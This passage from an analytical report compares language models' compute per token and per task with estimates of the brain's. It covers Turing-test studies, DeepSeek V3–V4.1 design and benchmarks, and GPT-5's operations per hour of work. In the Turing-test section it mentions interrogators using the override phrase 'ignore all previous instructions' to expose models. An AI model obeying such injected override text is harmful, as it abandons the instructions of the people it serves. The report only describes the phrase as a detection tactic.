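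The Finnish games were less demanding than their length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. Judges asked about five questions on average, compared with about 11 in Jones and Bergen's longer games, and each participant was answering someone else's questions at the same time.

Language models have done worse in other experiments. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests with older models, people identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in groups of four for three-minute chats, then everyone voted on who was human. The 17 human participants could usually tell people from models, though they made some surprising mistakes. The study was small, and group chat may pose problems that a conversation with one stranger does not.

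The questions interrogators ask may matter more than how long they have. Turing imagined them setting arithmetic and chess problems. In the five-minute studies, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers and could also ask about life on campus, which may help explain why they were harder to fool.

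The test therefore provides little evidence about whether Llama could do a person's job or sustain a friendship. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting hours, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. They think the test measures human-likeness, and that intelligence is only one of the things that make a witness seem human.

### What interrogators overlook

Software can detect differences that human interrogators miss. Hager and colleagues ran 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute studies through GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text. GPTZero was right 89 per cent of the time, while the human interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Giving the machine a persona prompt hardly affected GPTZero's accuracy but lowered the interrogators' from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero did poorly against ELIZA, whose replies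 do not come from a language model.

The differences also appear in shorter texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), researchers had nine open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, write one-sentence replies to social media posts in the style of particular users. Computer analysis still found systematic differences between these replies and human ones.

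People often use the wrong signs to tell a model from a human. Segersven and Henttonen found that Finnish judges who relied on language, especially slang and casual grammar, were wrong more often than right. Those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also commonly cited writing style, including typing errors, as the reason for their choice.

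Llama's result shows that about 10^15 FLOPs can produce five minutes of text that fits people's expectations of a human stranger. The result cannot show whether producing conversation that software could not distinguish from a human's would take more computation or only different training.

### Could a smaller model do it?

These experiments don't indicate that 405 billion parameters is the minimum needed to pass for human. GPT-4o, which passed for human in 77 per cent of the one-witness games, needs about a quarter as many FLOPs per token as Llama, even on Epoch AI's high estimate.

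A much smaller model came fairly close in a harder kind of test. For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on particular people's private messages. They had 114 participants hold three-minute chats with someone they knew, or with a model posing as that person. Participants accepted the small model as their acquaintance in 44 per cent of chats when it could look up memories drawn from old messages, and in 42 per cent when it could not. They accepted the real person in 71 per cent. Larger models were given sample messages and the memory system but no special training. Participants accepted the best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 25 per cent of chats, and GPT-4o in 5 per cent.

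| Model | Test | How often people took it for human | FLOP/s at speech pace | Share of 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Against a human stranger, 5 or 15 minutes | 56% | 2.7 × 10^12 | 27% |
| GPT-4o (size estimated) | One witness, with persona | 77% | 6.7 × 10^11 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without memory system | Posing as an acquaintance, 3 minutes | 42% (real people 71%) | 5.3 × 10^10 | 0.5% |

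The percentages are not directly comparable, because only Llama 3.1 405B had to compete with a person in the same game. Llama 3.1 405B is the smallest model of published size in these live experiments that people could not tell from a human. The 8-billion-parameter model did not pass, since participants believed the real person much more often. But it fooled them in more than two in five chats with a fiftieth of the larger Llama's operations per token, and it did much better than GPT-4o, which shows how much training on the right text can make up for size.

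In another experiment, *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions from social media with artificial ones. They found it harder to identify the real discussion when Llama 3 70B had written the artificial one than when GPT-4o had. Llama 3 70B needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, about a sixth of what the 405-billion-parameter model needs. However, people in this experiment read finished discussions and could not ask the participants questions.

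Strangers are probably easier to fool than people who know the person being imitated. In Shi and colleagues' *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some models' imitations of a person's messages at least as often as the real messages, while seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. The groups were tiny, but the result is plausible because strangers have no particular person to compare the messages with. A three-party test among strangers, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained for casual conversation, would show whether a model needs nearly as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B to pass.

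## DeepSeek-V3 to V4.1: fewer operations per token in open models

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' designs and parameters, so anyone can work out how much arithmetic the models need and how that changed between generations. According to DeepSeek's release list (2026), V3 came out in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later. Previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash came out in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash followed in September.

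The DeepSeek models from V3 to V4.1 are all mixtures of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that V3.2 differs from the last version of V3.1 only in how attention works, so V3.2 has the same parameter counts as V3. The figures for the later models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

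| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs per token | FLOP/s at speech pace | FLOP/s at thinking pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 6.2 × 10^11 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^11 | 8.2 × 10^11 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^10 | 8.7 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 3.2 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
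| V4.1-Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^10 | – | – |

Even V4-Pro, the largest, needs little more than a quarter of GPT-3's FLOPs per token. V4-Flash needs less than a thirteenth. All four are far below the brain range:

| Model | Times below 10^13, speech pace | Times below 10^16, speech pace | Times below 10^13, thinking pace | Times below 10^16, thinking pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
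| V3 and V3.2 | 41 | 41,000 | 16 | 16,000 |
| V4-Pro | 31 | 31,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| V4-Flash | 115 | 115,000 | 46 | 46,000 |
| V4.1-Flash | 94 | 94,000 | 37 | 37,000 |

V4-Flash would have to generate about 385 tokens per second to reach 10^13 FLOP/s. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) reports 88.6 tokens per second for a single user on four AMD accelerators. That is 27 times as fast as speech but takes only 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

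DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives much higher figures of about 250 billion FLOPs per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. These come from a discussion of training compute and are about three times the FLOPs for a forward pass, as expected if they include the backward pass.

### How a token reaches its experts

Each of V4-Flash's 43 layers has an attention part, which every token uses, and a feed-forward part with its own 257 experts. One of these, the shared expert, also processes every token. In all but the first three layers, a small routing component scores the other 256 experts using the token's current list of numbers, and the six with the highest scores process the token. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output. In the first three layers, a fixed rule picks from the 256 experts according to which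 token it is, regardless of the surrounding text.

An expert consists of three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 parameters, or about 25.2 million in all. This is enough to check the published totals:

All experts: 43 layers × 257 experts × 25.2 million ≈ 278 billion parameters

Experts used for one token: 43 layers × 7 experts × 25.2 million ≈ 7.6 billion parameters

Attention and the other shared parts make up the rest of both the 284 billion total parameters and the 13 billion used for each token. The model uses less than 5 per cent of its parameters for any one token.

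If the router kept sending tokens to the same few experts, most experts would go unused. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score during training and adjusts that correction after every step based on how many tokens the expert received. The correction affects which experts process a token but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

DeepSeek's models have many small experts, whereas GPT-4 reportedly has 16 very large ones and uses two for each token. V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer, plus a shared one, and uses six of the 384 for each token. It activates 3 per cent of its parameters per token, against about 15 per cent for GPT-4.

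Cannell took the brain to be a large, sparse network. V4-Pro fits that description better than GPT-3 does, but only loosely, because a router turns tens of millions of parameters on or off together, while neurons fire individually.

### Why V4.1-Flash has two active counts

In most language models, every token of a prompt has to pass through every layer, because each layer uses its own results for all earlier tokens when the model generates a new one.

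V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. To process the whole text, the upper 20 use information computed from the output of layer 20. All prompt tokens except the last 128 can therefore stop after layer 20, having used 8 billion parameters. The last 128 go through the upper layers too, because those layers also process the most recent text separately and in detail. Each token the model writes goes through all 40 layers and uses 16 billion parameters.

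The saving is large when a model reads more than it writes, as Llama 3.1 405B did in the Turing test. A typical conversation took Llama 1.3 × 10^15 FLOPs. V4.1-Flash would need roughly 3 × 10^13 for the same text, which equals three seconds of operations for a brain that performs 10^13 per second. Jones and Bergen did not test V4.1-Flash, so this compares only the number of operations.

V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters, not included in the 552 billion, in look-up tables that DeepSeek calls Engram. The computer uses the latest two, three or four tokens as an address and fetches the numbers stored there, which takes very little arithmetic. DeepSeek added the tables to separate memorizing from computing, since a model without them has to do both with the same parameters.

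### What the smaller models can do

DeepSeek used the same settings to test the base version of each model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
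| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |

V4-Flash uses about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, yet it scored higher on 17 of the 24 tests in *DeepSeek-V4*. It scored clearly lower on a few, including MATH and BigCodeBench, a harder programming test on which V3.2 scored 63.9 per cent and V4-Flash scored 56.8 per cent.

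Even when generating text, V4.1-Flash uses only a third as many active parameters as V4-Pro. DeepSeek describes the two base models as fully on par, which is a slight overstatement, since V4-Pro scored higher on 12 of the 16 text tests used for both. Most of the differences were small. The largest was on obscure facts, where V4-Pro's far greater total size probably helps. Size isn't the only factor, though, since V3.2 has more than twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash but scored slightly lower on these facts.

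After full training, however, the smaller V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on all 12 of the programming, security and office-work tests for which DeepSeek gives both results. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it completed 74.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.7 per cent for V4-Pro, 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek (2026) announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready.

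V4.1-Flash still trails the strongest closed models on harder tests. It completed 31.2 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, while Opus 5 completed 51.8 per cent. DeepSeek warns that similar benchmark scores do not mean V4.1-Flash matches the leading closed systems on the hardest tasks.

V4-Flash improves on GPT-3 far more in mathematics than on HellaSwag, where it scores 86 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-3 and 96 per cent for people. GPT-3 got about a tenth of five-digit additions right. The fully trained V4-Flash, answering directly, solved 41 per cent of the problems from the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics tournament for strong secondary-school students. It solved 95 per cent when it wrote out long reasoning first, which took the same compute per token but many more tokens. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro would rank 23rd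 among the human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

Part of the improvement comes from longer training. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, V4-Flash on 32 trillion and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion. Although V4-Flash has far fewer active parameters than GPT-3, its training took about eight times as many FLOPs. DeepSeek also credits better designs and more carefully chosen text.

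Better algorithms and longer training lower the number of operations a model needs for a given ability, so the count for any single model is an upper bound on what language requires. For most of the abilities in these tests, the bound was 7.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token with V3.2 in December 2025 and fell to 2.6 × 10^10 with V4-Flash less than five months later. Nothing suggests that V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters are the minimum.

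### The cost of a very long text

The counts so far leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For V4-Flash, this part adds about a tenth to the count when the text is 2,000 tokens long. But the V4 models accept up to a million tokens, about 750,000 words, and at that length attention takes more arithmetic than everything else combined.

V3.2 reduces the computation needed for attention with what DeepSeek calls a lightning indexer. For each new token, the indexer makes a rough comparison with every earlier one and picks the 2,048 that seem most relevant. The full attention calculation uses only those. Each rough comparison takes little computation, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Over a very long text, these comparisons become a large part of the computation in attention.

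The V4 models first shorten the text, using two alternating kinds of layer. One kind merges every four tokens into a single entry, then its indexer scores the entries and selects 512 of them in V4-Flash or 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens without merging them.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of V3.2's FLOPs per token, and V4-Flash 10 per cent. The paper's text gives no absolute numbers, but V4-Pro's published dimensions are enough to calculate them. It has 61 layers, about half of each kind:

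Scoring entries: 250,000 entries × 64 comparisons × 128 numbers × 2 FLOPs × 30 layers ≈ 1.2 × 10^11

Reading the selected entries: 1,152 entries × 128 comparisons × 512 numbers × 4 FLOPs × 30 layers ≈ 0.1 × 10^11

Reading the heavily merged entries: 7,940 entries × 128 comparisons × 512 numbers × 4 FLOPs × 31 layers ≈ 0.6 × 10^11

Active parameters: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10^11

The total is about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. If that is 27 per cent of V3.2's figure, V3.2 needs about 1.1 × 10^12. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lists 21 layers in V4-Flash with an indexer and 20 that merge 128 tokens at a time. With those counts, the same calculation gives 1.35 × 10^11 for V4-Flash. This is slightly more than 10 per cent of V3.2's figure because DeepSeek's percentages give less weight to operations on low-precision numbers.

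| Model | FLOPs per token, short text | FLOPs per token, after a million tokens | FLOP/s at speech pace, after a million tokens | Share of 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 37% |
| V4-Pro | 9.8 × 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 2.6 × 10^10 | 1.35 × 10^11 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 4.5% |
| V4.1-Flash | 3.2 × 10^10 | 5.6 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^11 | 1.9% |

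With a million tokens of context, V3.2 would need about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s at thinking pace, just below the lowest estimate for the brain. A comparison based only on active parameters would leave out the operations added by the long context. These matter less in ordinary conversation, since reaching a million tokens at speech pace would take more than 80 hours.

V4.1-Flash saves more by letting most layers reuse the selection that an earlier layer made. DeepSeek reports that the model's FLOPs per written token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. That figure also gives less weight to operations on low-precision numbers. With every operation counted equally, as in the table, the rise is about 60 per cent.

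Using less compute per token does not always reduce the compute needed for an answer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* describes an experiment in which V4-Flash selected the parts of a text for the indexer to scan. The indexer scanned 54 per cent less text per step, but the model took 2.78 times as many steps to answer, so the total amount scanned rose by 28 per cent.

### Four-bit and eight-bit arithmetic

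Each operation in these models also takes less work than the 32-bit FLOP that Carlsmith treats as standard. The V4 models store expert parameters in 4 bits each and most other parameters in 8.

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In the version Huang describes, these stand for 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, and the values in each small block of parameters are multiplied by a shared scaling factor. Such coarse rounding could damage a model trained without it, so DeepSeek rounded the parameters this way during the last stage of training so that training could adjust the model to it.

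In its comparisons, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. V4's experts multiply 4-bit parameters by 8-bit inputs, which current chips do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so these operations count as 0.5. V4-Flash's 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per token are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^10 16-bit FLOPs. If a 16-bit operation is also half the work of a 32-bit one, they are equivalent to about 6.5 × 10^9 standard (32-bit) FLOPs. At speech pace, V4-Flash would then be about 460 times below 10^13, compared with 115 times below without adjusting for precision.

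The need for this correction depends on how precise a model of the brain has to be. If 8-bit arithmetic is enough for a spike at a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, his operations are about the same size as V4-Flash's and need no correction. Moravec's estimate cannot be converted exactly because it is in computer instructions, which have no fixed precision. The correction is at most a factor of four, which is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the lowest and highest brain estimates, and it can only widen the gap between the brain and V4-Flash.

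The precision also depends partly on the machine. Huang's AMD chips have no circuits for 4-bit multiplication. An earlier version of the software converted the numbers to 8-bit integers when writing text, and the current version expands the experts' parameters to 16 bits when reading long prompts. V4-Flash requires the same number of multiplications either way, but these chips do some of them at higher precision than the parameters' 4 bits.

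## GPT-5: operations per finished task

DeepSeek's V4-Flash did far better at competition mathematics when it reasoned at length before answering, but it used many more tokens. A model that performs few operations per token can therefore still use many operations to finish a task.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good case for counting operations per task because Epoch AI has estimated both its size and the number of tokens it uses on work that takes a person an hour. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, but in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At two FLOPs per active parameter, that is 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, a range that includes GPT-3's 3.5 × 10^11. Bojie Li used a test of obscure facts to estimate that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion total parameters, which would make its active share 2.5 to 15 per cent. The active share of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is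 near the bottom of that range and that of GPT-4's leaked design is at the top, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

GPT-5 would perform 3.3 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at speech pace and 8.4 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at thinking pace, at most half the lowest brain estimate. But these rates apply only if it needs no more tokens than a person does. If it writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before a 50-token reply, the reply alone takes 5 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOPs, and the reasoning makes the total about 100 times larger. A brain performing 10^13 operations per second would take between 50 seconds and five minutes to match that total.

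### An hour of programming

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take over software tasks and tests whether models can complete the same ones. A typical task might be to debug a particular program. Combining the low end of Epoch AI's size estimate with its low figure of 100,000 tokens for an hour-long task, and then the high end with 1 million tokens, gives:

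Low: 100,000 tokens × 10^11 FLOPs = 10^16 FLOPs per human-hour

High: 1,000,000 tokens × 6 × 10^11 FLOPs = 6 × 10^17 FLOPs per human-hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so GPT-5 performs about 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPs for each second of human work it replaces. This range overlaps the lower part of the range of brain estimates. Its geometric mean is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is twice the lowest brain estimate and a fiftieth of the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

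| Brain estimate, operations per second | Brain's operations in an hour | GPT-5's FLOPs for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 0.28 to 17 times as many |
| 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 1/36 to 1.7 times as many |
| 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1/360 to 1/6 as many |
| 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 1/3,600 to 1/60 as many |

GPT-5 probably does more arithmetic than a programmer's brain if the brain runs at 10^13 operations per second, but it does less if the brain runs at 10^15 or more, even assuming the highest values for GPT-5's size and token use.

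The result is higher than the per-token comparison because GPT-5 uses so many tokens. A person at thinking pace gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, and GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many on these software tasks. The ratio can reverse on other work, such as translation, where Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would imply. Suppose a translator spends an hour on 400 words. GPT-5 could read the text and write the translation in about 1,100 tokens without reasoning first. That takes roughly 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 FLOPs, or at most 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s averaged over the translator's hour, which is far below any of the brain estimates.

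GPT-5's FLOPs per hour of human work differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between these two examples, although its FLOPs per token stay the same. No single number of FLOPs per hour of human work can therefore represent GPT-5.

### Reading, rereading and trying again

Epoch AI prices GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens at the output rate, which suggests that they are mainly tokens the model writes. A model also reads a lot when it works as part of an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a program that runs code. At each step, the agent sends the model a new request that normally contains the whole history of the task so far, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier steps.

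If the computer reprocessed the whole history for every request, the arithmetic would grow very quickly. If an agent makes 50 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the 50 requests together contain 2.55 million tokens. To avoid this repetition, companies keep the intermediate results in a cache. With a perfect cache, the computer processes each of the 100,000 tokens only once.

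Real sessions are even more repetitive. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request contained 142,000 input tokens and produced 444 output tokens, a ratio of 320 to one. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that caches can supply more than 95 per cent of the input. At 95 per cent, the computer would still have to process 7,100 new input tokens for the median request, 16 times as many as it writes.

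If Epoch AI's figures cover only written tokens, applying these proportions to GPT-5's software tasks gives a rough idea of how much reading could add to the operation count.

| What the count includes | FLOPs per human-hour | FLOPs per second of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's token counts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 |
| The same, with two attempts | 2 × 10^16 to 1.2 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^12 to 3.3 × 10^14 |
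| One attempt plus reading, 95% cached | 1.7 × 10^17 to 1 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^13 to 2.8 × 10^15 |
| One attempt plus reading, no cache | 3.2 × 10^18 to 1.9 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 |

The third row is probably too high for a one-hour task. SemiAnalysis selected sessions with at least 20 requests, and their histories were as long as a book. A shorter task gives the agent less to read, and GPT-5 may have written more reasoning per request than these sessions contained. Still, counting what GPT-5 reads could plausibly move its total from the lower edge of the brain range to somewhere inside it.

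Real systems can waste computation as in the no-cache row, because caches sometimes fail. In one setup that Quilici and colleagues tested, with the model MiniMax M3 on Nvidia chips, the cache supplied only 28.8 per cent of the input when it could have supplied 96 per cent. Each chip held only part of the cache, so when a request reached the wrong chip, the system processed the whole history again. It therefore processed about 18 times as much input as necessary. Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job, also begin with a fresh history. They appeared in 44 per cent of SemiAnalysis's sessions.

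Cached text also requires some computation, because attention relates each new token to the stored ones. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, this adds a little over a third to the FLOPs per token at a context of 142,000 tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the dimensions needed to calculate this for GPT-5.

Failed attempts add to the operations per finished task. If a model succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so a model that succeeds half the time needs two. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that this assumes each attempt is independent, and that a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again. The true average is then higher, and on some tasks the model may never succeed. If the task comes with automatic tests, a program can detect failures with little compute. Otherwise a person has to check the work, and the total should include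 the brain operations that takes. Human workers also fail, so a fair comparison would include their abandoned attempts.

### Counting digital workers

Epoch AI used the token figures to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, meaning how many people's work its chips could do on tasks that GPT-5 can perform. It also tried a method other researchers have used, which divides the available computing power by the brain's and so applies the logic of hardware parity to a whole workforce.

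Both methods start from OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models. Allowing for chips running below full speed much of the time, it estimated that they performed about 10^25 FLOPs a day, mostly in 8-bit or 4-bit operations.

The token method starts with the number of tokens OpenAI produces each day. At 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, 10^25 FLOPs a day would yield between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for companies that use OpenAI's models in their own software brings the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

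Dividing this by the tokens in a working day gives 80 million workers at thinking pace. If GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's software tasks, the result is 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates because it did not know how many GPT-5 tokens are equivalent to one human token. Its median was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks alone, so the thinking-pace figure seems to have affected mainly the upper end of the interval.

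The brain method needs no tokens:

10^25 FLOPs per day ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. But the ratio of those two figures is 70, or 60 if the first is left unrounded. The article's notes stress how uncertain both methods are but don't explain the 500. One guess is that it was left over from an earlier draft, since Epoch AI's summary of the article refers to "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 50 million would be 500 times 100,000.

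Part of that gap comes from counting different numbers of hours. Epoch AI counts the tokens a human worker processes in eight hours, whereas the other calculation counts a brain's operations over 24. Counting only eight hours of brain operations would give about 350,000 workers and reduce the gap to a factor of 20. One could defend counting all 24 hours because a brain has to sleep in order to work, whereas a company can give its chips to another task as soon as one finishes.

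| Brain estimate, operations per second | Workers from 10^25 FLOPs a day, brain counted for 24 hours | Brain counted for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 11.6 million | 35 million |
| 10^14 | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |
| 10^15 | 116,000 | 350,000 |
| 10^16 | 11,600 | 35,000 |

Dividing the same compute among 7 million workers gives the operations that each one uses:

10^25 FLOPs per day ÷ (7 million × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker

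Over an eight-hour day, the figure is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Either way, it falls towards the bottom of the brain range. If the brain ran at that speed, both methods would give 7 million workers. With the work spread over 24 hours, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval give 4 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per worker. The lower figure is well below the brain range, and the upper one is above Moravec's estimate.

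This relies on the same estimate of how many tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour's work as the count of FLOPs per task does, so it is not independent support for that count. The fleet figure also implies that OpenAI uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOPs for each token it produces (10^25 divided by 19 trillion), near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The model may be that large, the estimate of use may have missed some tokens, or the chips may have been doing other work.

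### Agents' tokens in 2026

Agents became much more common after Epoch AI made its estimate. At OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion (Downing 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of the agents' tokens were text that had already been processed, so these totals greatly overstate the difference in operations.

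Rough estimates based on what companies pay for agents put eight hours of an analyst's work at 7 to 30 million tokens, nearly all of them cached input. This total is several times Epoch AI's 800,000 to 8 million, but if the cache supplies 90 to 95 per cent of it, the computer has to process only about 400,000 to 3 million tokens. At GPT-5's FLOPs per token, this comes to about 10^12 to 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s over the eight hours, close to Epoch AI's range for software tasks.

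*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) instead starts from speed, assuming that a digital employee writes 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month. That is 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 2.9 million per eight-hour day, which again falls within Epoch AI's range. However, this figure is based on an assumed writing speed and does not measure how much work the model finishes. The article estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI had attributed to OpenAI alone. One of its methods divides the industry's revenue by the monthly cost of a digital employee, so it measures the work customers were paying for, whereas Epoch AI estimated the work the chips could do.

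Stronger models do not necessarily use more operations per task. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as its Opus models, but that much of the difference disappears because Mythos solves the same problem with fewer tokens. Price is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but a larger model could use more FLOPs per token and still use fewer per finished task. When V4-Flash reasoned at length, it used fewer FLOPs per token but more per finished task.

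OpenAI's computing power had also been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and the company kept using the same share of its chips to run models, it would have had about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs a day by October 2026, enough for about 28 million digital workers at the same number of FLOPs per worker. However, Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the chip industry's total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate of 28 million leaves out any such improvement because it assumes a fixed number of FLOPs per worker.

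In a newer Epoch AI forecast, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used expected shipments of fast memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They found that the top models could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, since each would run 168 hours a week instead of 40. The forecast doesn't use estimates of the brain's computation or of tokens per task, and an hour of an agent's time may accomplish much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

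### Tasks where equal time is the wrong measure

GPT-5 and a person rarely take the same time to finish a task, although dividing the task's FLOPs by the person's time makes it look as though they do. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5 would write 100,000 tokens in 17 minutes and a million in 2.8 hours, not counting time spent waiting for tools. At that speed, it is faster than a programmer on software tasks that need few tokens, slower on those that need many, and much faster than a person at translation. Total operations per task are a better basis for comparison than the rate at which the chips run, because the total does not depend on speed.

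Several agents can also divide the work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1 per cent of its users regularly ran its Codex agent for more than 60 hours in a single day by running several copies in parallel. In May 2026, 70.2 per cent of the individual users it sampled had asked Codex for at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 per cent had asked for one that would take more than eight. A language model estimated those times, and the figures cover requests whether or not Codex succeeded.

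When a model is better at a task than most people, it is hard to decide whose time to count. V4-Pro, which DeepSeek ranks among the best programmers on Codeforces, can solve problems there that most people could not solve however long they had. Competition mathematics is similar. The same difficulty arises in office work. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the work that employees in business departments did with Codex was engineering or coding, some of which they could not have done themselves.

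The choice of whose working time to use can change the result by as much as the choice between two brain estimates. Suppose a model uses 10^17 FLOPs to write a program. An expert might write it in an hour, which gives the model 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, nearly three times the lowest brain estimate. A beginner might need 40 hours, which gives 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of that estimate.

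## The hardware needed to run a conversation: Kimi K2.6 on a server rack, a small model on a gaming card

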